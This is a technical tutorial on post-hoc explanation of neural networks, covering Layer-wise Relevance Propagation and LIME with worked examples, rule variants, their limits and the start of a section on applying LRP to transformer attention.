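# Explaining Neural Networks After Training: Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, LIME and Their Limits

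## What LRP and LIME are asked to explain

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) and Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) explain single outputs of a trained machine-learning model. Both take one input, such as a photograph, and one output, such as the label "wolf", and score each part of the input by how much it contributed to that output. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP, and *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME.

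People need such methods because of how they build neural networks. In an ordinary program, a programmer can usually point to the line that produced a given result. A neural network has no such line because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how these models learn, not what they learn.

### From input to prediction

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Its input is a list of numbers: for a photograph, the brightness and colour of each pixel. The basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In symbols,

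$$a_k = g\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ik} + b_k\Big),$$

where $a_i$ is the output (the "activation") of neuron $i$ in the layer below, $w_{ik}$ is the weight on the connection from $i$ to $k$, $b_k$ is a constant and $g$ is the nonlinear function. A common choice of $g$ leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1, no constant, and inputs 3 and 1. The sum is 0.5, and the neuron passes 0.5 on. Raise the second input to 2 and the sum falls to −0.5, so the neuron passes on nothing.

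Most of the difficulty in explaining the network comes from the nonlinearity $g$, because it makes the effect of one pixel depend on the values of the others. Without $g$, the layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, and each input's share would be its weight times its value. Bach and colleagues trace the opacity of image classifiers to this nonlinearity.

The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. To convert the logits into probabilities, the network raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Logits of 2 for "wolf" and 1 for "husky" become probabilities of about 73% and 27%. A language model's final step works the same way, with one logit for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The model repeats this step for each word or fragment it writes, so a paragraph of its text is a series of separate predictions.

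Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The training program feeds the network examples with known answers and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network's answers are bad. It then calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts every weight a little to lower the loss. This method is called gradient descent. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) mentions trillions of such adjustments for large language models, which are trained to predict the next word of existing text. Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

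Nothing in this procedure asks for good reasons. A drop in the loss counts the same whichever pixels it came from. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, see the root of the difficulty here: ordinary training optimises prediction, and explanation methods then look for meaningful structure that the training never required. (They work at Guide Labs, which builds models with explanations designed in, so they have a stake in the argument.)

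### The husky in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier, which makes a convenient test case. They hand-picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They ran the photographs through the early layers of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained, and used the resulting activations to train a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position. It therefore classified a husky photographed in snow as a wolf.

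Snow is a spurious cue here because it predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. We can ask three different questions about this mistake.

LRP and LIME address the question of which inputs counted towards a model's output for one photograph and one fixed set of weights. Here, the snow counted and the animal hardly did.

*What in the data and training made the model use the snowy pixels?* The cause is in the 20 training photographs, and a map of the snowy pixels doesn't show it. A classifier could produce the same map after learning from thousands of pictures from a website where wolves happen to appear in winter, or because the borrowed network's earlier training had made snow unusually easy to detect. The first cause calls for new photographs, while the second might call for a different base network. The experimenters knew the cause because they planted it, but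 nobody starts out knowing it for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

A person cannot follow or correct this classifier's decision as it is made. The calculation has no readable step, such as "snow, therefore wolf", that someone could strike out. A map highlighting the snow is produced only after the classifier has chosen a label, and erasing the snow from the map does not change the classifier.

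*ExPLAIND* (2025), a paper on combining kinds of explanation, makes a similar division, sorting traditional post-hoc methods by whether they score input features, training examples or components of the model. It lists LIME and a version of LRP under input features. Methods that score training examples by their effect on the model's later behaviour are called training data attribution, and they try to identify what caused that behaviour. Neither input-feature methods nor training data attribution was designed to let anyone intervene partway through a decision.

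### Post-hoc, attribution, faithfulness

A post-hoc explanation is computed after a model's weights are fixed, by a procedure that played no part in its training. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) contrast such explanations with those provided by the model's own architecture. They add that post-hoc methods still tend to have modest requirements for the model, such as a differentiable output.

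*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which may convey something useful without revealing the mechanism. Lipton's example of the latter is people, whose explanations of their decisions can help even though they reveal little about how brains work. He also treats the transparency of the learning algorithm separately. For a linear model, one can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, but in 2016 there was no comparable guarantee for deep networks. It was therefore already possible to understand a model's prediction in one sense without understanding the process that produced the model.

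An attribution is a set of scores for how much each input feature, such as a pixel, image patch or word, contributed to a chosen output. The same photograph therefore has one attribution for "wolf" and another for "husky", though the two may look similar. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes an example in which the highlighted regions for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly identical. Such a map shows where the evidence is but not how the network uses it.

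It is hard to define how much a feature contributed to an output. Suppose a model multiplies two features with values 2 and 3 and outputs 6. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 6, so by that test the two contributions add up to 12. An equal split gives 3 each, which adds up correctly but rests on a convention. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) observes that the field has no agreed definition of attribution, and that each method computes some mathematical property of the model which people then read as importance. Plain gradients measure how much the output would change if a feature changed very slightly. Bach and colleagues point out that this has no direct relation to the size of the output. SHAP treats the features as players in a cooperative game and divides the output among them using the Shapley value, a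 rule from game theory.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. People easily confuse it with plausibility, which is how sensible the explanation looks to a person. Zhou and colleagues imagine a network that detects cancer in X-rays, trained on images from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that stamps the time in the corner of its images. The stamp predicts cancer, so the network may learn to read it. If it does, an attribution that highlights the tissue would look sensible to a radiologist but be false. In the husky case too, the faithful map looks absurd because it marks the snow, and a map that marked the muzzle and ears would be reassuring but wrong. Madsen and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, regard false but convincing explanations as a danger in themselves, because they lead people to trust a model more than they should.

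### Two routes to a set of scores

LRP explains a score, such as the logit for "wolf", by passing it backward through the network. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that fed into it, until the shares reach the pixels. The share that arrives at a neuron or pixel is its relevance. Positive relevance marks evidence for the label, and negative relevance marks evidence against it. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, a requirement called conservation, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints of this kind and allow several rules for dividing the relevance. The method needs the network's weights and its neurons' activations for the given photograph. It doesn't require the network to be trained in a particular way. Bach and colleagues applied it to an already trained network, without labels marking which pixels belonged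 to the animal.

LIME needs only the model's answers, not its internals. It makes many copies of the photograph with some patches greyed out, collects the model's probability of "wolf" for each copy, and fits a simple surrogate model to the results. The surrogate's weights are the explanation. The same program can therefore explain a neural network, a vote among a thousand decision trees, or a model that a company keeps on its own servers, provided the model returns an answer for each altered input. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the intended use with a doctor whose software predicts flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor decides whether to believe the prediction. They ask for local fidelity, meaning that the surrogate should match the model for inputs close to this one, though it may be quite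 wrong about other patients.

LRP and LIME can fail for different reasons. LRP uses the actual numbers inside the network, but a person chose the rule for dividing them. LIME requires no assumptions about the internals, but it depends on how the model responds to images with parts greyed out, which may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

### Two criticisms

One criticism is that even a perfectly faithful attribution describes only what a fixed set of weights does with an input, so it cannot show how training produced the behaviour. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue for studying training dynamics, meaning how weights and behaviour change during training, and why. They allow that asking why a model did a certain thing on a certain input has some value for product assurance and compliance, but they consider "why did the model develop this behavior?" the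 more scientific question. Naomi Saphra, one of the paper's authors, told Quanta Magazine that most researchers study how a model works, usually by looking inside it at the end of training, whereas she studies why it came to work that way.

Saphra named this habit in a 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, which compares studying finished models to studying animals without considering evolution. The essay accepts that some claims need no training history, such as the claim that a particular neuron responds to a particular property. "Snow counted for this label" seems to be such a claim. The criticism is therefore that the husky map doesn't answer the question about causes, not that the map is false.

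"Post-hoc" means only that the weights stay fixed while someone computes the explanation, so training need not have finished. A developer can save a checkpoint a tenth of the way through training and run LRP or LIME on it just as on the final model. The Gradient essay recommends analyzing checkpoints whatever the method, and says that this adds very little work. It lists public families of language models with intermediate checkpoints, including Pythia and MultiBERTs. Commercial models are harder to study this way because, as Saphra told Quanta Magazine, companies rarely release such checkpoints. Maps from successive checkpoints could show when a classifier began to rely on snow, but they would not by themselves show what caused the change. The essay says that causal claims require interventions.

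The other criticism is that the explanation comes from a separate procedure applied after the model has produced its output, so it does not let a person understand or correct the decision while the model is making it. Rudin objects to building a second model to explain the first, and recommends inherently interpretable models, whose explanations are part of the computation that produces the output. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, extends the objection to public administration and law. He argues that someone who disputes a LIME explanation of an official decision is disputing an approximation that a different system constructed, so the dispute does not affect the decision.

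This criticism combines two complaints. The first, that the explanation comes from another model, applies to LIME, which relies on a surrogate model. It applies less well to LRP, which uses the network's own weights and activations, although the backward pass is not part of how the network reached its answer. The second, that the explanation comes after the output, applies to both methods, but it matters less when someone can read the explanation before acting. The doctor with the flu prediction has time to read the list of symptoms and overrule the software. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes a setting without that pause, in which a robot makes hundreds of decisions a second, each depending on others, and explaining them one at a time misses the chain of reasoning that connects them.

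## Computing an LRP explanation

Computing an LRP explanation takes one ordinary run of the network and one pass back through it. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is small enough to do both by hand:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-0.5x_2),\qquad f=h_1+h_2.$$

ReLU turns negative sums into zero, and the constants added inside each neuron, known as biases, are all zero here.

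### One pass forward, one pass back

The forward pass is a normal prediction, except that the program keeps every activation. For the input $x=(1,2)$ the activations are $h_1=3$ and $h_2=1$, and the output is $f=4$.

The next step is to choose which output to explain. The small network has only one, but a classifier has one per class. Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016) on implementing LRP uses VGG-16, an image network with 1,000 classes, and a photograph of a castle. The network's top scores are 11.0 for "castle", 9.5 for "church" and 9.4 for "monastery". The code multiplies the list of scores by a mask that is 1 at "castle" and 0 everywhere else, so the backward pass starts with 11.0 units of relevance at one neuron. LRP usually starts from the logit rather than the probability, because the probability of "castle" also depends on the other 999 logits. The resulting map explains the castle score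 but not why it is higher than the score for "church".

Then the relevance moves backward, one layer at a time. Let $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$ be the amount that neuron $i$ contributes to the sum inside neuron $j$ in the layer above. The basic rule divides neuron $j$'s relevance in proportion to these amounts:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

The fraction is neuron $i$'s share of the sum inside neuron $j$, and the outer sum adds up the relevance neuron $i$ receives from all the neurons it feeds. The ReLU step passes relevance through unchanged, as *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes.

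In the small network, $h_1$ contributed 3 to the output of 4 and $h_2$ contributed 1, so their relevances are 3 and 1. Within $h_1$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ contributed 1 and 2, so they receive relevances of 1 and 2. Within $h_2$, they contributed 2 and −1. These sum to 1, which equals $h_2$'s relevance, so $x_1$ receives 2 and $x_2$ receives −1.

The last step adds up the relevance that arrives at each input. $x_1$ receives $1+2=3$ and $x_2$ receives $2-1=1$, so the explanation is $(3,1)$. For a colour photograph, the program also adds the red, green and blue scores of each pixel to get one number per pixel.

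Montavon's code handles each layer with four array operations. It computes the weighted sums, divides the relevance by them, sends the result back through the weights, and multiplies by the activations. Convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, also compute weighted sums, so the same four operations work for them. Max-pooling layers keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, but the tutorial treats them as averaging layers when propagating relevance backward.

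### Conservation and the biases

The relevance in the example totals 4 at the output, $3+1$ in the hidden layer and $3+1$ at the input. This conservation holds because each neuron's shares add up to one.

Conservation is a weak requirement. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that a method could satisfy it by dividing the output equally among all pixels or by assigning all of it to the first pixel. Checking that the scores sum to the output can reveal a calculation error, but a correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are right.

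Most real networks have biases, and with them the input scores generally don't add up to the output. Suppose $h_2$ has a bias of 1, which raises its sum to 2 and the output to 5. The inputs still contribute 2 and −1 to $h_2$'s sum, so they receive 2 and −1 of its relevance, and the remaining 1 belongs to the bias. The input scores are still $(3,1)$, which add up to 4, while the output is 5. In the general formula given by Bach and colleagues, a neuron with bias $b_j$ and total sum $z_j$ passes on a fraction $1-b_j/z_j$ of its relevance. With a negative bias, that fraction exceeds one. For example, a bias of −0.5 would lower the output to 3.5, but the input scores would still add up to 4.

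Programs handle the bias in different ways. The software documentation *LRP Rule Overview*, from Julia-XAI, includes the bias in the denominator, so the bias receives a share of the relevance. The formula above leaves the bias out, which preserves the total by giving that share to the inputs. With a bias of 1, the scores become $(5,0)$. Bach and colleagues mention another option, distributing the leftover relevance among the inputs afterwards. Splitting it equally gives $(3.5,1.5)$. These three reasonable treatments of the same bias give $x_2$ scores of 1, 0 and 1.5, although its contributions are the same each time. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, ask only for approximate conservation, because a bias may be something that no input explains.

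### The basic rule is gradient times input

For a ReLU network, the basic rule turns out to be a simpler calculation in disguise. Define $c_i=R_i/a_i$, the relevance per unit of activation. Putting this into the basic rule gives

$$c_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{a_j}{z_j}\,c_j,$$

where $z_j$ is the sum inside neuron $j$ and $a_j=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)$. The ratio $a_j/z_j$ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. But that is also the slope of ReLU, so the equation is the chain rule that software uses to compute gradients. It starts from $c=1$ at the output and arrives at the input with $c_i=\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes with input $i$. Multiplying by the input recovers the relevance:

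$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

In the example, a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output at a rate of $1+2=3$, and a small increase in $x_2$ raises it at a rate of $1-0.5=0.5$. Multiplying these rates by the inputs 1 and 2 gives $(3,1)$ again.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove the equivalence in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* and credit two groups who had shown it in 2016. The 2017 version keeps the bias in the denominator, so the result also holds for networks with biases, though the scores no longer add up to the output.

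The equivalence makes the basic rule easy to compute, but it also gives the rule the faults of gradients. In a deep network, the gradient can change abruptly between two nearly identical inputs. Samek and colleagues give this as one reason gradient-based explanations are noisy, and they trace spurious negative scores to the implicit comparison with an all-zero input, which is usually far from the actual one. Most other LRP rules are attempts to avoid these problems.

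### Rules for noise and negative evidence

When a neuron receives 5 from one input and −4.9 from another, the two nearly cancel and the neuron passes on 0.1. If its relevance is also 0.1, the basic rule assigns the inputs relevance scores of 5 and −4.9. Two of the largest scores in the map may then come from a neuron that hardly affected the output.

The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

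$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

With $\epsilon=1$, the cancelling neuron gives its inputs only about 0.45 and −0.45. The extra 1 would hardly affect a neuron with a sum of 100, so the rule mostly reduces the relevance passed back through neurons with weak or cancelling sums. Negative evidence stays in the map, reduced along with the positive. However, epsilon absorbs some relevance. The two-input network shows this with $\epsilon=1$, which is far too large for such small sums but makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The hidden relevances become $\tfrac35\cdot4=2.4$ and $\tfrac15\cdot4=0.8$. The inputs then receive 0.6 and 1.2 from $h_1$, and 0.8 and −0.4 from $h_2$. The scores are $(1.4,0.8)$, so 1.8 of the original 4 units have disappeared.

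Published values of epsilon vary widely because people use it for two purposes. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) sets it to $10^{-16}$, which only prevents division by zero. The default in Julia-XAI is $10^{-6}$, and *CLEVR-XAI* uses 0.001. In the middle layers of VGG-16, Montavon's code sets it to a quarter of the typical size of the sums in the layer, which is large enough to change the heatmap.

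The gamma rule increases the positive weights before dividing:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i(w_{ij}+\gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'}a_{i'}(w_{i'j}+\gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\,R_j,$$

where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Negative contributions still count, but for less. With $\gamma=1$, the cancelling neuron gives 0.20 and −0.10, which still adds up to 0.1. As $\gamma$ grows, the rule approaches one that ignores negative contributions altogether and divides relevance among the positive ones. This is the positive-contributions rule, or $z^+$ rule. Applied to the small network, it leaves the division of $h_1$ as it was, at 1 and 2, but gives all of $h_2$'s relevance to $x_1$. The scores are $(2,2)$.

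| Rule | Scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ (output 4) | Relevance of 0.1 at a neuron receiving 5 and −4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 and 1 | 5 and −4.9 |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon=1$ | 1.4 and 0.8 | 0.45 and −0.45 |
| Gamma, $\gamma=1$ | 2.33 and 1.67 | 0.20 and −0.10 |
| Positive contributions | 2 and 2 | 0.1 and 0 |

The alpha-beta rule divides the positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^+}-\beta\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1.$$

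The user chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to set how much negative evidence the map shows. Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ gives the positive-contributions rule. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the positive contributions receive twice the neuron's relevance in total, and the negative ones subtract an amount equal to that relevance. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, recommend the second setting for many networks because it gives sharp, good-looking heatmaps, which makes the maps plausible but not necessarily faithful to the network.

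Ignoring negative contributions makes maps less noisy, but it can also assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. Suppose an input raises one active neuron and lowers another by the same amount, and the output is the sum of the two. The changes cancel, yet the positive-contributions rule gives the input relevance for the first neuron and ignores its negative contribution to the second. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists among LRP's properties that, under certain rules, a feature can receive relevance even if the model's output does not depend on it.

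Pixels need a rule of their own. All the rules so far multiply by the input value, so a pixel with the value 0 gets no relevance however much its darkness mattered. Pixel values may also be negative, depending on how the programmer scaled them. The $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule, which Montavon and colleagues introduced, uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, $l_i$ and $h_i$:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}-l_iw_{ij}^+-h_iw_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'}\left(x_{i'}w_{i'j}-l_{i'}w_{i'j}^+-h_{i'}w_{i'j}^-\right)}\,R_j,$$

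where $w^-$ is the negative part of the weight. The numerator measures how far the pixel is from the value that would have been worst for neuron $j$, so it is never negative. If the inputs of the small network could range from 0 to 3, the scores would be $(1.8,2.2)$. Even inside $h_2$, where its weight is negative, $x_2$ now gets a little credit, because a value of 3 would have held $h_2$ down more than the actual 2 did. In Montavon's digit example, the map of a "3" marks two bars of empty background beside the digit, and he explains that ink there would probably have turned the 3 into an 8.

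### Mixing rules by layer

People rarely use one rule throughout the network. Montavon's code for VGG-16 uses the basic rule in the top layers, epsilon in the middle, gamma with $\gamma=0.25$ lower down and the $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule at the pixels. The code is based on *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), an overview by Montavon, Binder and others. Near the output, negative contributions help to distinguish one class from another, so discarding them loses useful information. The lower layers have many more neurons, and noise has built up over more layers, so it makes sense to favour positive contributions there.

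Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, describe earlier work by Sixt and others which showed that if the positive-contributions rule is used in every layer, the backward pass multiplies together one all-positive matrix per layer, and the product quickly settles into a single fixed pattern. The class chosen at the top can then change the brightness of the map but not its shape, and normalising the map for display removes the difference in brightness too. Using the basic rule in the last, fully connected layers makes the map depend on the class again. But according to Sixt and Landgraf, the pattern from the lower layers stays fixed, and the upper layers can only make regions of it brighter or dimmer, for example on an 8-by-8 grid.

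*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that mixed rules give more faithful maps than any single rule. But someone has to choose the mixture, which *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes as the main weakness of the family, because the settings have to change with the dataset. They also have to change with the network. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026) tested three image networks on 1,000 photographs and found that faithfulness suffered when $\beta$ was too high or $\gamma$ too low. For one of them, SwinV2-Tiny, it gives $\gamma=10$ as an example of a value that is too low and $\gamma=1000$ as an example of a suitable one, whereas the tutorial used $\gamma=0.25$ for VGG-16.

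### The deep Taylor argument

Bach and colleagues chose their rules because they conserved relevance and worked well. Soon afterwards, Montavon and colleagues proposed deep Taylor decomposition, an attempt to derive the rules from a mathematical principle.

The principle is Taylor's theorem. Close to a reference point $\tilde x$, a smooth function is approximately its value at $\tilde x$ plus its slope times the distance from $\tilde x$. If the function is zero at $\tilde x$ (a "root point"), the first part vanishes and the slope terms divide the whole output among the inputs:

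$$f(x)\approx\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde x}(x_i-\tilde x_i).$$

For an image, a good root point would be the same picture with only the object blurred out. Finding such a point for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible. Montavon and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to one neuron at a time, where roots are easy to find.

The choice of root determines the rule. The neuron $h_2$ has slopes 2 and −0.5 and received the inputs $(1,2)$. With $(0,0)$ as the root, the terms are $2\times1=2$ and $-0.5\times2=-1$, as in the basic rule. Lowering only the input with the positive slope until the neuron reaches zero gives the root $(0.5,2)$. The terms are then $2\times0.5=1$ and 0, as in the positive-contributions rule. The root closest to $(1,2)$ in a straight line is about $(0.53,2.12)$, and its terms are 0.94 and 0.06. Choosing the closest root always divides relevance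 in proportion to the squared weights, so this is called the $w^2$ rule. It suits inputs that can take any value.

Montavon and colleagues prove that, for a network with one hidden layer whose outputs are summed, like the small one here, the $w^2$, positive-contributions and $z^{\mathcal B}$ rules conserve relevance and never produce negative scores if no bias is positive. The positive-contributions rule also requires nonnegative inputs. They tested the rules on a network trained to detect a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9, keeping its biases at or below zero throughout training so that the conditions held. Ordinary Taylor decomposition with the nearest root lost much of the relevance. The layer-by-layer versions conserved it, and the $z^{\mathcal B}$ map matched the digit better than the $w^2$ map did.

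For deeper networks, we must also assume that a neuron's relevance equals its activation times a constant. This "constant" depends on the rest of the network, but Samek and colleagues argue in the 2016 paper that it depends only very weakly on any single neuron below, because two sums dilute the effect. Sixt and Landgraf reply that this can hold only within the region around the input where the network's slopes stay the same, and that the rules don't guarantee that the root points stay inside that region. They compared the slope at each root with the slope at the input for 1,000 inputs to a three-layer network with random weights. All four rules they tested produced some roots with different slopes. This refutes a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how large the error is in a trained network.

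Their theoretical objection seems to me the more serious one for the choice of rules.

If the roots stay fixed while the input varies slightly, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root, which is close to what it was meant to improve on. If the roots move with the input, the formula gains extra terms that depend on how the roots move. The theory places almost no limits on that movement, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory could justify any explanation.

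Deep Taylor decomposition therefore shows what comparison each rule makes, but not which rule is right. It also doesn't cover every rule in use. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) notes that the derivation includes the alpha-beta rule only for $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, which leaves out the popular setting of $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$. A map from a rule outside the derivation may still be faithful, but one has to test this, for instance by randomising the network's weights and checking whether the map changes.

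### A share of the score is not an effect

An input's relevance score can differ from the amount the output would lose if that input were set to zero. Setting $x_1$ to zero gives $h_1=2$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1)=0$, so the output falls from 4 to 2, a loss of 2. Setting $x_2$ to zero gives $h_1=1$ and $h_2=2$, a loss of 1. The basic rule's scores of $(3,1)$ match the loss only for $x_2$, and the positive-contributions rule's scores of $(2,2)$ match it only for $x_1$.

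The mismatch for $x_1$ comes from the ReLU. Without $x_1$, the sum in $h_2$ falls by 2, from 1 to −1, but the neuron's output can fall only to zero. The basic rule uses the slope at the actual input and ignores that limit. The losses from removing each input separately add up to 3, but removing both lowers the output by the full 4, so no set of scores that adds up to the output could equal both losses. Ancona and colleagues note more generally that the results of backward methods are hard to relate to any change in the output. Someone who wants to know what would happen without a feature should remove it and run the network again, although setting it to zero is itself a choice of baseline.

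Relevance also differs from sensitivity. In the 2016 paper, Samek and colleagues compare the two on a photograph of a scooter. Sensitivity, computed from the gradient alone, is high on the empty street because adding motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score. The LRP map marks the scooter because LRP divides up the score the network actually gave.

How LRP divides the score depends on the rule. With $(3,1)$, $x_1$ matters three times as much as $x_2$, and with $(2,2)$ they matter equally. Both results describe the same network and input, and both add up to 4. The rules differ in whether they reduce $x_2$'s relevance for lowering $h_2$. The network's weights don't determine whether they should, so a heatmap without its rules and settings is an incomplete explanation. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares rules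 in a sensible way, keeping the model and the starting logit fixed so that any difference between maps comes from the rule.

### Signs of a faulty computation

The simplest check is to add up the relevance in each layer and compare the totals with the output. Some loss of relevance is normal with epsilon or biases. In the example with $\epsilon=1$, 0.8 units disappear between the output and the hidden layer, and another 1.0 between the hidden layer and the input. With the basic, gamma or positive-contributions rule and no biases, the totals should agree apart from rounding. If they don't, the layer where the total first changes is the place to look for the error.

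If the total relevance grows, the alpha-beta rule may be the cause. When a neuron has no negative contributions, the second fraction in the formula is zero divided by zero. If the code treats it as zero, setting $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ doubles the neuron's relevance and subtracts nothing. Applied throughout the two-input network, this gives scores of $(8,6)$, which total 14 even though the output is 4. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* found the rule unstable in this situation, with many zeros among the inputs and weights, and switched to the epsilon rule.

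Confusing sign conventions has a similar effect. Bach and colleagues, and *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), write the rule with a plus sign and require $\alpha+\beta=1$, so the setting others write as $\alpha=2, \beta=1$ becomes $\alpha=2, \beta=-1$. Using $\alpha=2, \beta=1$ in their version can triple the relevance at every layer.

Scores can become huge while their total stays correct, because positive and negative scores cancel, so it is worth adding up the positive and negative relevance separately. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis* proves that, under the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=1+\beta$, the positive scores after $t$ layers add up to at most $2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t$ times the output. For $\beta=1$ and ten layers, this bound is about 524,000 times the output. Real maps may stay far below it, but conservation alone does not rule out scores that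 large.

Some activation functions cause explosions by themselves. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, outputs about 0.5 when its input is close to zero. A sigmoid neuron with a sum of 0.01 therefore multiplies what it passes back by about 50, although the slope there is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule gave meaningless maps for networks with sigmoid or softplus functions, with relevance concentrated on a few features. ReLU and tanh output zero for a sum of zero, so they avoid this problem.

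ReLU networks also allow an exact test of the code. If every layer uses the basic rule and the denominators include the biases, the scores must equal gradient times input, which any deep-learning library can compute separately. For other rules, the scores can be compared with those from a second implementation. Sixt and Landgraf compared their code with Captum, a public library of explanation methods, and the results differed by less than $10^{-8}$.

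## Applying LRP to transformer language models

Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, contain operations that the rules described so far do not cover. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and represents each one by a list of numbers called an embedding. Its layers update these lists, and the final list at the last token is converted into one logit for every possible next token.

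Attention moves information between tokens. From each token's list, an attention layer computes three new lists by weighted sums: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token $j$ with the key of each token $i$ that it can see, which gives a match score $Z_{ji}$. Softmax, the function that also turns logits into probabilities, converts the match scores into attention weights $A_{ji}$ that add up to 1. The output for token $j$ is the average of the values, weighted by attention:

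$$Z_{ji}=\frac{Q_j\cdot K_i}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad A_{ji}=\frac{e^{Z_{ji}}}{\sum_{i'}e^{Z_{ji'}}},\qquad O_j=\sum_i A_{ji}V_i,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. Between attention layers, feed-forward layers process each token separately, mostly with ordinary weighted sums. Normalisation layers rescale each token's list to a standard size.

### Where the rules for weighted sums fail

In an ordinary layer, each contribution is an activation times a fixed weight, so all the relevance goes to the activation. In attention, both the attention weight $A_{ji}$ and the value $V_i$ depend on the input. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove in *AttnLRP* that the total relevance doubles if a program applies the basic rule to the values while treating the attention weights as fixed, and then to the attention weights while treating the values as fixed, because each step distributes the full relevance.

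Softmax has a different problem. If all $N$ match scores are zero, every attention weight is still $1/N$, so part of the output doesn't come from any match score and acts like a built-in bias.

Normalisation is the worst case for gradient times input. Doubling every number in a token's list leaves the normalised list almost unchanged, so the method assigns those numbers almost no relevance in total. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that the fraction of relevance kept is $\epsilon/(\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x])$, where $\mathrm{Var}[x]$ is the variance of the numbers in the list and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With the common value of $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, about a millionth of the relevance remains.

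### The AttnLRP rules

AttnLRP keeps the epsilon rule for weighted sums and passes relevance unchanged through any nonlinear function with one input and one output. It adds rules for products, softmax and normalisation.

Suppose a token attends to two others with match scores of 1.39 and 0, which softmax turns into attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The first token's value is 2 and the second's is 7. The output is $0.8\times2+0.2\times7=1.6+1.4=3$, and we assume its relevance is also 3.

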